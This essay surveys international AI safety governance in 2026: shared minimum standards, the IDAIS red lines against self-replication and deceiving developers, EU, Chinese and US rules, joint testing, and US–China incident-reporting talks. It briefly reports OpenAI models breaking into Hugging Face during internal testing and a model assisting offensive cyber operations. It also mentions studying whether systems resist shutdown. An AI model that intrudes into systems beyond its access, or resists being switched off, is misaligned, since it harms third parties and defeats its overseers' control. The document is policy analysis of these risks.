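A ban on helping with pathogens works only if every capable developer obeys it. A backup AI system must differ from the one it replaces, but both can follow the same ban. A Korean model and a Swiss model, for example, can both refuse to help with a pathogen and still have different parent models, training data and views on marriage. A shared minimum standard therefore reduces the danger that critics of diversity fear most, and pluralists give up very little.

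The Biological Weapons Convention is a precedent for agreement this broad. Nearly 190 states have joined it, including many that agree on little else. But governments found it much easier to agree on the ban than to check that everyone kept it. The treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

A shared minimum standard could also introduce a shared flaw. Suppose ten independent developers adopt a safety method that cuts each one's risk of catastrophic failure from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The chance of at least one failure falls from 18.3 to 4.9 per cent. If the method also has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would make all ten fail, the figure is 5.8 per cent. That is still far below 18.3 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail together has risen from almost zero to 1 per cent. This is a reason for governments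 to agree on the result they want and let developers choose different ways of achieving it.

### What scientists have agreed on

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them with the Pugwash conferences, which influenced several arms treaties during the Cold War. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings between 2023 and 2025, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

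The participants in Beijing recommended red lines for AI development. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it can do these things. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University among the signatories.

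The list is close to a draft of a shared minimum standard, but parts of it are vague. It's hard to say whether OpenAI's models crossed the cyberattack line when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the scientists defined it as causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and nobody has the job of deciding what counts.

The Singapore Consensus covers more topics but commits its contributors to less. More than 100 experts from 11 countries took part in the first edition in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists research problems that include evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and verifying that they work as specified. Experts could support this list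 without agreeing on what developers must do. Researchers from rival countries can work out together how to test whether a system resists being switched off, even if they disagree about who should have the authority to switch it off.

In July 2026 all members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first dedicated meeting on AI governance, according to the European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026). The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups put safety first, while governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. A safety floor made up only of prohibitions would not give many governments what they most want. MacAskill's draft treaty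 tries to solve this by offering profits and access to models in return for obeying the limits.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Even a short list of forbidden harms requires someone to define harm. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, argue that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada, Amharic and Icelandic. They use the term semantic sovereignty for a community's right and ability to have its language, culture, values and knowledge represented accurately and fairly in digital systems. A government that runs a foreign model on its own chips can still depend on the developer's judgment of what counts as an insult, so owning data centres doesn't secure semantic sovereignty.

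Mukherjee and Mathew give the example of a term that carries a caste meaning. A model may recognise the term but miss the insult because it falls back on assumptions from its original training. Translating an English safety policy into Kannada would not help. They propose that native speakers and cultural experts write a set of principles. A model would then criticise and revise its own answers using those principles, a separate model would score the answers, and further training would reward high scores. Anthropic developed this method, called Constitutional AI. Because the principles are written down, testers could see whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge or because it ignored a rule.

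The proposal does not specify who speaks for a community. If the committee that writes the Kannada principles comes mainly from privileged castes, it may leave out the words that other speakers find most degrading. Mukherjee and Mathew acknowledge that consensus is hard to reach and that norms change.

Most of the harms they discuss are not catastrophes in the sense used here, but mass violence can be. Before the Myanmar army's 2017 campaign against the Rohingya, Facebook had few staff who could read Burmese, and UN investigators later called its response to hate speech slow and ineffective. Nearly every culture may accept a rule against inciting massacres, but only people who know the language and its slurs can apply it in time.

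### Which rules can be separated from culture?

We can test whether a rule belongs in a shared minimum standard by asking whether one model could satisfy two countries' different versions of it. If one country requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of requests for help with nerve agents and another requires 99 per cent, a model that refuses 99 per cent satisfies both. But if one country requires a model to defend its ruling party and another requires political neutrality, no single answer satisfies both.

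Different cultures can share a ban on helping with biological and chemical weapons. They will disagree about borderline cases, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, but those disagreements are more about science and risk than about ways of life. Culture does affect how people phrase requests, and a model that refuses in English may comply in another language, so the shared rule has to be tested in each language and culture.

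Standards on cyberattacks are harder to agree on, because many governments employ their own hackers and would want an exception for them. Governments might all sign a rule against AI that attacks hospitals or power grids without human orders, but probably not a ban on AI helping with any cyberattack.

Standards for political speech and deference to the state cannot be shared across cultures. The Indonesian paper IndoSafety treats support for regional separation as harmful, while a Scottish or Catalan voter would expect a chatbot to make the case for it. Governments also disagree about whether a model should help the police identify the organisers of a peaceful protest, and a global rule either way would impose one country's politics on the others.

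Almost everybody agrees that people must be able to shut down a dangerous system, but the dispute over the Fable order showed that they disagree about who those people should be. A shared minimum standard could require every developer to prove that it can stop its own systems. If the standard also named the government entitled to order a shutdown, it would settle a question of sovereignty that most states want to keep open.

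Research on pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI that serves people with conflicting values, is mostly about the choices that remain once minimum safety standards are set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular outlook, and models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. All three still need a separate set of limits. If users can steer a model towards any outlook, something must stop them from choosing one that condones poisoning people. A developer that wants to show every reasonable answer has to decide which answers are reasonable, and so again decides what counts as harm.

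### Three sets of rules

The rules in force in late 2026 overlap only partly. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, and, in the United States, voluntary federal programmes and state laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
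| Main scope | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Generative AI services for the public | Federal: companies that volunteer. California: models above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Testing | Developers must evaluate these models, including by simulating attacks on them, and reduce systemic risks | Services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms | Federal: voluntary testing before release. California: large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk |
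| Reporting | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights | Illegal content that the provider discovers | California: critical safety incidents, mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk |

China's security assessment covers political content. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Providers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. A European model would probably fail if it spoke frankly about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or if it declined every question about Chinese politics.

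A service could also do well on politically sensitive questions and still fall short in Europe, where developers of very large models must check for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. A regulator can learn little about catastrophic misuse from good behaviour on such questions. Kimi K3, for example, assisted British and American testers with offensive cyber operations.

Incident reporting rules also differ. If an American company's AI agent destroyed a French manufacturer's records but injured nobody, the property damage could make this a serious incident under European law, but it might not count as critical in California. The Chinese measures don't apply to models that developers haven't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover an accident during internal testing, which is how the attack on Hugging Face began.

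Many national models fall outside the strictest rules because their training uses too little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. South Korea's A.X K1, with 33 billion active parameters and about ten trillion training tokens, would therefore have taken roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold. Exempting such models is sensible if only the most capable models can help cause a catastrophe. However, these laws do little to fix a small national model that has gradually stopped refusing harmful requests, unless other rules cover it because of how people use it.

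American practice is changing quickly. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, assess early versions of their models. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that in June the president ordered a voluntary system of government review of models before release. It adds that several states now require incident reports, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes outside evaluation.

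### Testing across borders

Governments can cooperate on tests even if their laws differ. In 2025 the international network of government AI institutes, which did not include China, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Korean, Swahili and Telugu. In 2026 Singapore AISI brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to test whether AI applications would leak private data in English and regional languages. They found that the applications behaved inconsistently and were inadequately protected across languages. The institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents could complete routine office tasks without leaking data.

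These exercises help with the local part of a shared rule, because native speakers can try disguises that an English-speaking tester might not think of. But data leaks are far less serious than catastrophes. Tests for help with biological weapons are harder to share, because detailed questions and correct answers could help an attacker. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's offensive cyber skills together, but their countries are long-standing allies. We don't yet have a comparable example of joint testing by the United States and China.

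### What the September agreements require

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six American companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Crowell & Moring, it contains four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop the models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent auditor will assess them, and a committee of the board will receive the reports.

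None of this depends on American culture, and the dangers are similar to those that Chinese and Western scientists named in Beijing. But each company can interpret the commitments for itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that examined quite different things. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law could remove that risk by setting the standard, but the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

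Four days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". The White House nevertheless said that the two leaders had agreed to use "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

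The two announcements commit the governments to talk and set up the channel, but not to test any model or restrict any developer. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do major economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

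The plans grew slightly in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also doesn't specify how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

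*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments may find it easy to endorse human control because each can take it to mean control by its own officials. A channel for reporting AI incidents is still useful, because neither side has to accept the other's politics to warn it about a runaway cyberattack.

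### One global body or many?

If governments agree on minimum safety standards, someone has to maintain them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare a single international body with a patchwork of smaller ones.

A patchwork lets governments or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Powerful states are better at this than weak ones. When developing countries wanted a UN trade body to deal with intellectual property, richer countries moved the subject to another organisation and later to the World Trade Organization. The rules in a patchwork can also conflict. For years countries adopted certain gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, although those gases warm the climate.

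A single international body can impose consistency. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. But a single body takes a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the round of talks that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. AI models can change several times in that period. A single body also gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure, and if it fails, everything under its control is affected, whereas a patchwork would fail that broadly only if all its bodies failed at once.

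That last advantage resembles the pluralist argument for having several AI systems and has the same weakness. Five regulators that rely on the same testing company or the same flawed question set could all approve a dangerous model.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict agreements attract few members, while those that nearly every country can join tend to be weak. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A short set of minimum safety standards eases this trade-off because it requires less of each country. Countries with frontier projects could adopt strict rules on weapons and loss of control without waiting for agreement on speech or privacy.

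Cihon and colleagues reached no general verdict. They thought a well-designed central body could help, but locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies contradicted each other, cooperated, and filled gaps in the rules.

Six years later, governments still choose their forums. The United States sent a working-level official to the UN meeting in Geneva, negotiated with China directly, and left six companies to draft standards among themselves. The first round of rules on weapons and loss of control needs only the few governments that could stop a frontier project. The United States and China now have most of those projects, but they have no shared test for any of them.
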